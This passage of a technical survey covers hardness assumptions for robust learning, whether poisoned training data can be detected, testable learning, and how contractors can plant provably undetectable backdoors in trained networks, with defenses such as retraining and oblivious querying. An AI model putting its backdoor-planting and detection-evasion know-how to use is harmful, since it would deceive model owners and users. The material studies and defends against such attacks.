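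| LWE is hard | Halfspaces with arbitrary or Gaussian inputs, Massart noise, ReLUs with Gaussian inputs | Open; the new quantum attack does not cover the version used here |
| Random XOR formulas are hard to refute | Halfspaces and ReLUs with arbitrary inputs | Open; known easy cases have specially designed constraints |
| Sparse noisy parities are hard | Halfspaces with Gaussian inputs (a weaker bound) | Open |
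| Planted clique with a leaked secret is hard | Sparse means | Open, and less tested than ordinary planted clique |
| Small-set expansion hypotheses | Checking moments, means of resilient distributions | Open |
| ETH and close relatives | Running times for halfspaces with a margin and for small ReLU networks | Refuted in October 2026 |

### Fast algorithms outside the SQ model

An SQ lower bound does not depend on unproven assumptions, but an algorithm that looks at individual examples may still solve the problem quickly. The classic case is learning a parity on d bits without noise. SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries to find which bits the parity depends on, but Gaussian elimination finds them from slightly more than d examples, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2.

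Suppose now that d is 1,000 and 5 percent of the labels are wrong. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen equations are all correct is about 5 × 10^−23, so repeating elimination until it works is infeasible. Elimination also adds up the errors, as with LWE, so a sum of 100 such equations is correct only about 50.001 percent of the time.

Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, found a similar shortcut for some hidden-direction problems. Suppose every example's component along the hidden direction v is exactly +1 or −1, with equal probability. This distribution matches the first three moments of N(0, 1), and low-degree tests need about d² examples to detect it, or a million when d = 1,000. Their algorithm finds v from d + 1 examples, or 1,001 when d = 1,000.

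The method relies on the fact that any 1,001 vectors in 1,000 dimensions satisfy a linear relation, λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … = 0, whose coefficients are easy to compute. Taking the dot product with the unknown direction v gives λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … = 0, where s_i = v·x_i is the hidden sign of example i. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which looks for short vectors in a lattice, can then find the small whole numbers s_i that satisfy this equation in polynomial time. Once the signs are known, the equations v·x_i = s_i determine v.

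This needs extremely high precision. There are about 2 × 10^301 possible sign patterns, and if the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, most of the sums lie within a few units of zero. If noise shifts the true sum by much more than 10^−301, many wrong patterns fit as well as the right one. More examples help only a little, because LLL may return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest. Zadik and colleagues mention a concurrent algorithm that uses 2d examples and also tolerates only noise that is exponentially small in d. For evenly spaced layers, noise of size 1/poly(d) already turns the task into a form of continuous LWE, which is hard if worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

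The hard cases in robust learning contain far more noise than this. In the contaminated example with three matched moments, the clean points and the forged clusters both have a standard deviation of about 1 along v. In the striped examples for Gaussian halfspaces, a label shows whether v·x lies in a positive or a negative stripe but not where in the stripe it lies, so there is no exact equation to solve. An attacker who accidentally created exact structure could hide it by adding a little random noise to the forged points.

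### Counterexamples that tolerate noise

The counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture are more troubling than Gaussian elimination or LLL, because the algorithms used in the counterexamples still work when random values replace a small constant fraction of the data.

Buhai and colleagues hide a polynomial over a finite field in a large table of bits that encode its values at many points, then scramble the rows and columns with a random relabeling. Any moderately large set of entries is distributed exactly like coin flips, so low-degree tests have no advantage. But the polynomial's values form an error-correcting code, and a decoder can recover the polynomial even when most of the values are wrong. An algorithm can therefore guess which log n or so rows contain the key to the table and run the decoder for each guess, which takes time n^O(log n).

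Songtao Mao's counterexample in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* avoids this search. The algorithm takes a small part of the table, extends each column with products of its entries, and applies Gaussian elimination to the extended columns. In a table with hidden structure, the undamaged columns lie in a space of low dimension, so they are linearly dependent. Noise damages many columns, but each column is short, so enough of them remain undamaged. The algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the table.

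Some features of these examples are uncomfortably close to robust learning. Mao's construction also works for Gaussian data, using the same step with which Klivans and Kothari turned random signs into Gaussian inputs. Buhai and colleagues also get a polynomial-time algorithm when the table's rows and columns represent different things, such as examples and features in a training set. They also give two rotation-invariant distributions over matrices that can be distinguished by the largest eigenvalue but not by low-degree tests. Mao cites robust subspace recovery, in which most of the interesting data lie near an unknown subspace, as another problem where a fast, noise-tolerant algorithm beats the low-degree prediction.

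The hidden-direction problem still differs from the table constructions in that its examples are independent draws that are Gaussian except along one direction, which could be any direction in space. This leaves little room for an error-correcting code, which needs carefully chosen relations among many entries. For some choices of A, such as evenly spaced noisy layers, the reduction from LWE also supports hardness, and it applies to every algorithm. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart's bounds for ordinary Gaussian means and covariances come from the SQ model alone, so a new kind of noise-tolerant algorithm would threaten them more.

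### Random XOR formulas, planted cliques and expansion

Daniely's theorem on halfspaces assumes that no efficient algorithm can refute a random K-XOR formula with N unknowns. Refutation becomes easy at about N^(K/2) constraints, because two of them then probably involve the same K unknowns. Multiplying these two constraints cancels the unknowns and leaves a sign that is predictable if the formula is mostly satisfiable. Daniely's simplified proof assumes hardness at N^(K/4) constraints, well below that point.

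The same trick works for any group of constraints in which every unknown appears an even number of times. If such a group has 10 constraints and each is wrong with probability 1 percent, the product has the expected sign 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in a random formula. In an expanding formula, every small set of constraints involves many different unknowns, so there are no small groups of this kind. Their absence explains why low-degree tests and sum-of-squares programs fail on expanding formulas, and it led several researchers to conjecture that expansion alone makes noisy XOR hard.

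*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) disproved a strong version of that conjecture. It constructs formulas that have nearly the best possible expansion, yet an algorithm can detect a hidden assignment in them even when a third of the constraints are wrong. The formulas have 2^(log² N) constraints, up to constants in the exponent, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in that number. The algorithm works because the unknowns in each constraint form an affine subspace, which makes the problem equivalent to decoding a Reed–Muller code.

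The constraints in these formulas involve a number of unknowns that grows like a power of log N, as in the strongest form of Daniely's theorem. But a random constraint almost never forms an affine subspace, so the algorithm does not undermine the theorem. It does remove one reason for believing the assumption, by showing that expansion does not guarantee hardness. In April 2026, Błasiok and colleagues still described noisy XOR with random constraints as believed to be hard below the known threshold, and noisy parities as conjecturally hard. If sparse noisy parities turned out to be easy, this would matter little here, because the LWE-based bound for Gaussian halfspaces is stronger.

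Planted clique has withstood decades of attempts to find hidden groups much smaller than √n in polynomial time, and Wein calls hardness based on it perhaps the "gold standard" in this area. Its one weakness is that every pair in the hidden group is connected, so the structure is exact, like that of a noiseless parity. Brennan and Bresler's bound for sparse means is less vulnerable to an algorithm that exploits exact structure, because their reductions also work from a noisier version of the problem. Their bound still assumes that leaking some information about the hidden group does not make the problem easy.

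Assumptions can also gain support. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are NP-hard even to approximate. The proof has a certificate in the proof checker Lean. Raghavendra and Steurer's small-set expansion hypothesis, which Hopkins and Li used for one of their results on robust mean estimation, implies this conjecture, so refuting the conjecture would also have refuted the hypothesis. The proof rules that out, but it does not by itself establish the hypothesis or the stronger version, with a unique set, that Hopkins and Li needed for their other theorem.

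### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each satisfied if at least one of three given variables has its required value. Trying every assignment of values means checking up to 2^n of them. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the assumption that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for deciding whether all the conditions can be satisfied at once needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

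Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The saving grows very slowly with n. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is still 0.97n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the exponential time hypothesis, and both results have proofs in Lean.

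Robust-learning papers used ETH mainly to determine how fast the running time must grow as a problem gets harder. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) studies inputs of length at most 1. Its benchmark is the lowest error any halfspace achieves when examples closer than γ to its boundary also count as mistakes. The paper gives an algorithm that outputs a halfspace with error at most 1.01 times this benchmark, plus ε, in time of about 2^(1/γ²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent and a polynomial factor. Halving γ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exponent from 100 to 400. Assuming a randomized form of ETH, the paper also proves that no learner that outputs a halfspace can run much faster, even if its error only has to be within some constant factor of the benchmark.

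This bound is easy to repair. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into data with a margin γ of about 1/√n, so 2^n becomes 2^(1/γ²). The theorem gives only 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))) because the proof loses a small factor in the exponent. The new 3-SAT algorithm saves no more than this kind of factor, so one could replace ETH with the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes time 2^(n^(1−o(1))) even when the number of clauses is roughly proportional to n. The new algorithm does not contradict this assumption, and the theorem would stay the same.

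*Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves two such bounds for fitting ReLUs with weights of length at most 1 and squared error at most ε above that of the best fit. Both bounds apply to algorithms whose output must have the same form as the functions it is compared with.

If Gap-ETH holds, no algorithm can train sums of two or more ReLUs in time 2^o(1/ε), even when some choice of weights fits the data perfectly. Gap-ETH states that it takes exponential time to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from ones where every assignment violates a constant fraction of the conditions. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT exactly can make this distinction, so a subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT would also refute Gap-ETH.

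The lower bound for a single ReLU with arbitrary labels, which rules out time 2^o(1/ε²), rests instead on the assumed hardness of finding the densest group of a given size in a network. It assumes that even a constant-factor approximation takes time exponential in the number of nodes N when each node has at most a constant number of links. The new 3-SAT algorithm breaks this assumption too. A circuit with a number of gates proportional to N can count the chosen nodes and the links among them, and a 3-SAT formula with proportionally many variables can describe that circuit, so the algorithm finds the densest group exactly in time 2^o(N).

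Both ReLU bounds could still be true. The reductions turn a fast training method into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT or the network problem, but they don't turn a fast 3-SAT algorithm into a fast training method. The best algorithms in the paper, which take time 2^O(1/ε²) for one ReLU, may still be close to optimal, but there is no longer a proof from a credible assumption that their exponent is optimal. The same is true of a bound in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020), which used Gap-ETH to rule out time d^o(1/γ²) when an attacker can slightly perturb every coordinate of a test input. Goel and colleagues' NP-hardness results for fitting one or more ReLUs do not depend on ETH.

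In one case, a claimed lower bound has become false. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) studies how much extra data a fast learner needs when there is no attacker. In its construction, the input includes a logic formula, and the labels encode the formula's solution in an error-correcting code. A single useful example reveals the formula, so a slow learner can solve it and predict every label. A fast learner needs on the order of n examples to read the solution from the labels. Under ETH, a learner limited to a small constant times n examples would need 2^Ω(n) time.

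If the formulas are 3-SAT formulas, the new algorithm solves them in 2^o(n) time, so the exponential bound is wrong. Blanc and colleagues also used a more general assumption, that some problems whose solutions take p(n) steps to check require 2^Ω(p(n)) steps to solve. According to Computational Complexity, the refutation leads to a faster simulation of all such computations on standard Turing machines, which contradicts this assumption too. The underlying theorem holds however long 3-SAT takes. If 3-SAT takes 2^(n^0.99) time, a fast learner still needs at least about n^0.99 examples, almost as many as before. A weaker form of the tradeoff requires only that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve all NP problems.

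The other assumptions in the table do not conflict with the new algorithm. The assumptions about planted cliques, parities and random XOR formulas rule out only algorithms much faster than this one, and the usual LWE assumption rules out only algorithms that run in time 2^(r^β) for β below 1.

### Lattices after November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in time n^O(log n), far less than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) explains that the algorithm attacks module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) says that designers use this structure to make cryptography more efficient, and that the best practical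 attacks essentially ignore it.

In the simplest structured version of LWE, one random list of coefficients produces several equations. With r = 2, for example, the list (1, 2) gives two equations, with coefficients (1, −2) and (2, 1). In plain LWE, every equation has its own independent list. The reductions to halfspaces and ReLUs use plain LWE, which suits a learning problem because the training examples must be independent.

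CIRG reports that Anthropic found no improved quantum or classical attack on mainstream cryptosystems based on unstructured lattices. Other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind these systems, and the reviewers regard this as meaningful evidence for their security. They also mention slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH. Even if someone extended a speedup of that size to plain LWE, the assumption behind the learning bounds could still hold.

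A larger improvement would damage the learning bounds more than it would damage cryptography. If plain LWE could be solved in time 2^√r, cryptographers could respond with larger keys. But Tiegel's reduction produces training examples whose number of features grows faster than 2^√r, because the polynomial that separates the layers has degree at least about √r. Writing down one example would then take longer than solving LWE directly, so the reduction would no longer rule out a fast halfspace learner.

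The SQ bounds would still hold in that case, but they would be weaker evidence about other algorithms. The noisy layers in Tiegel's construction form a hidden-direction problem that takes SQ algorithms exponential time. An LWE algorithm that solved this problem in time 2^√r would be a noise-tolerant method outside the SQ model, and researchers have not yet found one for problems of this kind.

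## Can a defender tell from the data alone that they were poisoned?

The bounds so far limit how well an algorithm can learn from poisoned data. A developer who doubts that learning will succeed might settle for knowing whether the 10,000 messages contain poison, or which messages are forged. Success at one of these three tasks does not guarantee success at the others.

In the newsletter attack, about 2,000 copies of one message have evenly split labels. If clean mail always has consistent labels, the developer can tell that someone has tampered with the data, but not which copies are mislabeled or what the true label is. In the invoice attack, the developer might find and delete all 500 forgeries and still have no genuine invoices to learn from.

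Learning can also succeed when detection is impossible. Suppose clean data are single numbers drawn from N(0.125, 1) and η is 0.05. The densities of N(0.125, 1) and N(0, 1) overlap in 95 percent of their area. The attacker can replace the surplus 5 percent on the right with points on the left, so that the data become a sample from N(0, 1). No test can detect this, because clean data could also come from N(0, 1). Yet the average is off by only 0.125, and an error of order η is close to the best possible.

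### Poisoned samples that pass for clean ones

In high dimensions, an attacker can also get poisoned data past fast tests that a slow test would catch. In the covariance attack, two forged clusters hide an unusually small variance along a secret direction v. A histogram of the data along v would expose the attack by showing a narrow peak with a small bump on each side. But the defender doesn't know v, and a fast SQ algorithm needs about d² examples to detect the attack.

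The moment-matching attack on the mean also gives the defender what appears to be a clean sample from the wrong Gaussian.

A filter can only remove points, so it cannot restore those an attacker has deleted. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that the spectral filter does not correct for deletions and that its error guarantee allows for them.

When a filter removes nothing, the data may still be poisoned, but the poison can do only limited harm to the estimate. When a filter does remove points, some of them may be clean. With the filter that Klivans and colleagues use for classification, about half of the removed points may be clean.

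Checking higher moments catches more attacks. When a moment differs clearly from its Gaussian value, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues constructs a polynomial that takes extreme values on many of the forged points, so a filter can find them. The covariance attack first shows up in the fourth moments, but 1,000-dimensional data have about 42 billion of those.

### Testing whether a mean is zero

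Detection can also require many more samples when the data may be contaminated, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose a defender wants to know whether a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction has mean zero or a mean at distance at least ε from zero. On clean data, the defender can add up n samples, divide by √n, and compute the squared length of the result. The squared length is about d if the mean is zero and about d + nε² if the mean is at distance ε. Since it fluctuates by about √d, on the order of √d/ε² samples are enough, and no test can do substantially better. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, the test is right two times out of three with about 3,000 samples.

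A Huber attacker with η = 0.05 can defeat this test by adding a cluster at distance 3.8 on the opposite side of the origin. The overall mean is then exactly zero, so more samples don't help. The cluster raises the variance along its direction from 1 to 1.76, but a defender needs about 17,000 samples to detect this from the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, for fixed ε and a contamination rate η of ε/100, every test needs a number of samples at least proportional to d. For d = 10,000, the requirement rises from the order of 100 samples to the order of 10,000. However, the constant in the proof is of order (η/ε)⁴, so at η = ε/100 the proven minimum stays below one sample until d reaches hundreds of millions.

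The proof uses the correlation χ(u, v) between two hidden directions. A test on n samples can work only if the average of (1 + χ(u, v))^n over random u and v is clearly above 1. Without contamination, χ(u, v) is about ε²·(u·v), which is typically of size ε²/√d. After the attacker cancels the mean, only terms in (u·v)² and higher powers remain. For fixed ε and η these are of order 1/d, so n must be of order d.

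Learning the mean to within ε takes on the order of d/ε² samples with or without contamination, as long as η is small compared with ε. For fixed ε, testing therefore loses its sample-size advantage over learning. A defender might as well estimate the mean robustly, for example with the Tukey median, and check whether the estimate is close to zero.

### Testable learning

A developer can often do without knowing whether the data contain poison, provided there is some way to tell whether the learned classifier is any good. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed a framework for this, now called testable learning. The algorithm may reject the data instead of returning a classifier, but it must meet two requirements:

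- Whatever distribution the examples come from, the algorithm rarely accepts them and then returns a classifier with error above OPT + ε.
- If the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, such as a Gaussian, the algorithm usually accepts.

Without the second requirement, it could simply reject everything.

No finite sample is enough to test directly whether inputs are Gaussian. Someone could draw an enormous list of Gaussian points once, then sample only from that list. This distribution is as far from a Gaussian as possible in total variation, but a sample from it looks Gaussian until points repeat. For inputs of d random bits, a direct test exists, but it needs about 2^(d/2) samples, or 3 × 10^150 for d = 1,000.

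Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm instead compares the inputs' low-degree moments with those of a Gaussian, then runs polynomial regression. They proved that low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces well under every distribution that passes this check. The algorithm ran in time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), and they report that follow-up work reduced this to d^Õ(1/ε²), the same as for polynomial regression without a test. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes this combination of moment checks and polynomial regression as the basis of much of the later work.

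For other classes, the test can take far longer than the learning. Agnostically learning monotone functions on random bits takes time of about 2^√d for fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any testable learner needs 2^Ω(d) time. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 3 × 10^9 steps for agnostic learning and 10^301 for testable learning. They found a similar gap for convex sets with Gaussian inputs.

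A testable learner can accept poisoned data, because OPT refers to the distribution the learner sees, including any poison. Suppose a Huber attacker contributes 5 percent of the examples, some halfspace labels all clean mail correctly, and the algorithm accepts with ε = 0.01. That halfspace errs only on forged examples, so OPT is at most 0.05 and the returned classifier has an error of at most 0.06 on the mixture. Even if all its mistakes fall on clean mail, its error there is at most 0.06/0.95, or about 6.3 percent. The developer can trust the classifier without knowing whether there was an attack. An attacker can still force a rejection by adding inputs that distort the moments, but the developer then knows something is wrong.

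### Testing assumptions about the labels

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's test checks only the inputs, so the learner still has to handle the worst possible labels, which makes it slow. Much faster algorithms exist for Massart noise, where every label has a limited chance of being wrong. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such an algorithm safely when the noise might not be Massart.

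No Gaussian input appears twice, so nobody can estimate how often a particular input receives a wrong label. The algorithm therefore checks only what matters for accuracy. It first runs a known learner for Massart noise, which returns a halfspace v through the origin. Let v* be the unknown best halfspace. The two make the same mistakes wherever they agree, so the error of v exceeds that of v* by

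2·Pr[v errs and v, v* disagree] − Pr[v, v* disagree].

If the inputs are Gaussian and the halfspaces are at an angle θ, they disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs. If 40 percent of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, v errs on about 40 percent of the inputs where the halfspaces disagree. The excess is then about (0.8 − 1)·θ/π, which is not positive.

The algorithm has to confirm this for every possible v*, but trying them all would take exponential time, so it cuts space into thin slabs perpendicular to v and compares the low-order moments within each slab with their Gaussian values. This confirms both probabilities to within, say, 10 percent, plus a small additive error. Since 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.9 is still negative, v is nearly optimal.

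Massart noise can be uneven, so the mislabeled inputs may not look Gaussian. But we can treat the noise as evenly spread errors, some of which the attacker then corrects. The inputs that stay mislabeled are then a subset of a Gaussian sample, and Goel and colleagues designed a test that every such subset passes. The test only bounds the first probability in the formula from above, but an upper bound is enough here.

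For any fixed limit on the noise below 50 percent, the algorithm takes polynomial time. Whenever it accepts a dataset, the halfspace's error on the sample is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee holds for any dataset, including one that an attacker corrupted after seeing the whole sample. The algorithm must reject some datasets with adversarial labels, since otherwise it would solve the agnostic problem faster than the SQ bounds allow. A developer could try it first and use the slower algorithm only after a rejection.

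When the noise rate is 50 percent, the labels are coin flips and learning is trivial because every classifier is equally good. Yet Goel and colleagues proved that an SQ testable learner that accepts such data needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(1/ε²)). The LWE-based bound for agnostic learning also applies to testable learning. Suppose a fast testable learner accepts coin flips, and we run it on the striped labels from the LWE reduction. If it rejects them, it distinguishes them from coin flips. If it accepts them, it must learn them as a fast agnostic learner would. The reduction rules out both if LWE is hard.

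Testing also requires much more computation as the noise approaches 50 percent. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, extended the positive result to halfspaces with any threshold, in time d^polylog(1/ε) for a fixed noise limit η. They also proved an SQ lower bound of about d^(1/β²), where β = 1 − 2η. At 45 percent noise the exponent is 100, ignoring constants. Learning without a test does not require this much time.

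### A theorem that effective poisoning is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They argue that any effective attack is detectable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers attackers who add a trigger to some training examples and may change the labels.

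Their definition of "effective" uses conformal prediction, which gives each possible label of a new input a p-value. This is the share of examples in a dataset that fit at least as badly as the new input does with that label. The labels with p-values above a threshold r form the prediction set. Suppose the attacker wants the filter to label an advertisement with the trigger as genuine. The attack is effective on this message if two conditions hold:

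- Relative to the clean data, "genuine" has a p-value below r and below that of "spam".
- Relative to the poisoned data, "genuine" has a p-value above r, and "spam" does not.

The clean prediction set then excludes "genuine", while the poisoned one contains nothing else. The Conformal Separability Test computes both sets and flags the message if they have no label in common. If both datasets are in fact clean, each set misses the true label with probability at most r, so false alarms occur at most 10 percent of the time for r = 0.05. (The paper's figure is 9.75 percent, but its proof treats two samples as independent although they share the test input. The bound of 2r does not need that assumption.)

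Detection thus follows almost immediately from the definition of an effective attack. But to run the test, the defender needs a dataset known to be clean and an input that carries the trigger. Esfandiari and colleagues say they do not know how much clean data the test requires, and they leave open whether poisoned examples could have the same distribution as clean ones.

They put small patches on photographs from CIFAR10 and traffic signs from GTSRB, two standard image collections. They then tested 500 clean and 500 patched images that the networks had not seen in training. The table gives results for r = 0.05.

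| Dataset | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success | Patched images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test works well against strong attacks. In the first and fourth rows, the percentages for success and missed images add up to more than 100, so the test apparently missed some patches that fooled the network. This is consistent with the theorem, because its definition of an effective attack requires more than a wrong answer. Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters some training images so that the network misclassifies one specific unaltered image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test had a miss rate of 9 percent and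 a false alarm rate of 3 percent.

These results are consistent with the lower bounds because clean reference data make detection much easier. In the one-dimensional example, no test can detect the attack from the poisoned numbers alone, but comparing the averages of 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean numbers usually reveals the shift of 0.125. In the covariance attack, 3,000 clean points in 1,000 dimensions are enough to find v approximately, as the direction of smallest variance. A histogram of the poisoned data along that direction then shows the forged clusters. An input with the trigger also shows the defender where to look. The developer of the spam filter has only the 10,000 messages and does not know the trigger, so neither method is available. With enough clean messages, the developer could also train on them alone and discard the suspect ones.

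## Is a defender with the training data better off than one with only the weights?

For some training methods, no fast test of a finished model's weights can reveal a backdoor, even if the defender also examines the training data. The data are still useful because a defender who has them can retrain the model.

### What no fast inspection can reveal

Suppose a company hires a contractor to train its filter on 10,000 honest messages. The contractor wants a filter that works well on ordinary mail but gives the opposite answer when a message contains a small secret change. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call such a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the contractor's model from an honestly trained one. A test may do slightly better than a coin flip, but its advantage must shrink faster than any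 fixed power of 1/d as d grows.

If one-way functions exist, every training method has a backdoor that cannot be detected just by submitting inputs and reading the answers. Without the contractor's secret key, no fast algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the tampering.

The theorem about weights covers fewer models. Its main case is random Fourier features, a 2007 method for training a network with one hidden layer. The method draws the hidden layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and fits only the output layer to the data. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no fast test can detect, even with all the weights and training data. With the key, the attacker can flip the answer on essentially any input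 of d numbers by changing about d^c of them, where c can be any fixed fraction. For d = 1,000 and c = 1/3, that is ten numbers. A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which researchers have linked to the hardness of planted clique.

The test would find nothing in the training data, because the contractor runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The company could ask for those numbers, repeat the computation and get exactly the same weights. But this would not rule out tampering, since no fast algorithm can tell the contractor's numbers from truly random ones.

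The theorem also limits what a buyer can certify. A perfectly robust model never changes its answer when an input changes slightly. If a training method that produces such models has an undetectable backdoor, then no fast test can distinguish them from backdoored models that anyone with the key can fool on every input.

### A version that does not depend on computing power

These theorems leave room for a slow test, or for a fast one if the underlying problems turn out to be easy. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, closed most of that gap for deep networks that meet three conditions:

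- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix, which reduces d numbers to a much smaller number m and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers change distances between points only by bounded factors, so they neither merge distant points nor tear close ones apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

This backdoor instead lets the attacker take any input and produce another that the network maps to almost the same output. In a system that compares pictures by their outputs, this could create a false match.

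Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no test, however long it runs, can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one with an advantage much above √(m/d). For d = 10,000 and m = 100, this limit is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. If both kinds of network were equally likely, a test would then identify the one it was given at most about 55 percent of the time.

This part of the result needs no unproven assumption. The hardness of lattice problems is needed only to prove that nobody without the key can find equally close pairs in polynomial time. An exhaustive search would find such pairs, even in honest networks. The attacker's only advantage is knowing where one of these weaknesses lies, and the weights contain almost no information about its location.

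The guarantee is weak for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues tried their backdoor on a network that reduces pictures of 784 pixels to 256 numbers in its first layer. For that network, √(m/d) is 0.57, so the formula would allow a test that is right 79 percent of the time. They did not determine the exact figure for such sizes. The second condition also rules out ordinary classifiers, including a spam filter with a single output, because a classifier has to compress its input to one number per class. The experiment therefore used a network that turns pictures of clothing into long lists of numbers for comparison.

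The 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features is undetectable, but it gives its owner no real advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger ways to fool the model than the key provides. They also describe a 2024 result that uses program obfuscation to plant backdoors in a wider class of networks, including language models. However, even the honest models in that result must contain obfuscated circuits, which no ordinary training run would produce.

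### Training again with fresh random numbers

A company with honest data can defeat all of this tampering by discarding the contractor's model, drawing its own random numbers and running the training method again. It doesn't need to determine whether the old model contained a backdoor. The new model is honestly trained, and the contractor's key gives no special control over it because the contractor chose the key without knowing the new random numbers. A new deep network of the type Bogdanov and colleagues studied would still have pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs, but nobody would know where to find them.

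The company does have to train its model from scratch. Training the contractor's model a little further may achieve nothing, because an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent does not change. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 for every loss function, but they left open whether a backdoor can both survive further training and go undetected when the weights are inspected. The company must also avoid any random number generator supplied by the contractor, since controlling the generator is enough to plant a backdoor.

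If the company retrains the model itself, it loses what it hoped to save by hiring a contractor. Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, describe an alternative in which an honest party supplies the random numbers and the contractor returns a short cryptographic proof that it trained the model correctly. Such proofs are not yet efficient enough to use on large models. They also require the company to specify the training procedure, which is difficult if it hired the contractor for expertise and not just for computing power.

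Neither remedy helps against poisoned data. As Vafa and colleagues point out, someone can follow a cryptographic protocol and still feed it false data. If 500 of the 10,000 messages carry the attacker's phrase and a false label, every training run that follows the protocol may learn to give that label to messages containing the phrase, whatever random numbers it uses.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought a backdoor planted through the training data would probably be detectable, because a 2018 spectral method had exposed such attacks. They based this judgment on known attacks and did not prove it, and fast SQ tests can miss forged points like those in the covariance attack. A developer who retrains on data of uncertain origin therefore has to solve the robust learning problem instead of the inspection problem.

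### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defenses keep the suspect model and change how the defender uses it. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to an input many times and returns the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and 98 percent of the noisy copies get the same answer, moving the input by less than 2.05 cannot change the most common answer. But an attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere around a chosen input, so that smoothing returns the attacker's answer. The model's average accuracy hardly changes, because the affected region contains so little ordinary mail. The defender can also try to recognize triggers as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* proves that this can be done efficiently for every class of functions with a fast PAC learner, and for some classes that may not have one.

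Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead query the model at inputs far from the one in question. The idea goes back to 1980s work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo N but gives wrong results on a randomly scattered 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. All three steps are correct for at least 55 percent of the choices of u, so the most common result over many choices is very probably x + y, and the user doesn't need to learn which inputs the program gets wrong.

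The same approach works for a model whose correct output is close to a linear function of the input, if the inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region. To get a trustworthy answer at x, the defender picks a random line through x and two points on that line, chosen so that each point on its own looks like a typical input. The defender then fits a linear function to the model's answers at the two points and uses it to predict the output at x. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median prediction. An attacker could spoil this only by corrupting the model's answers on a large share of typical inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect.

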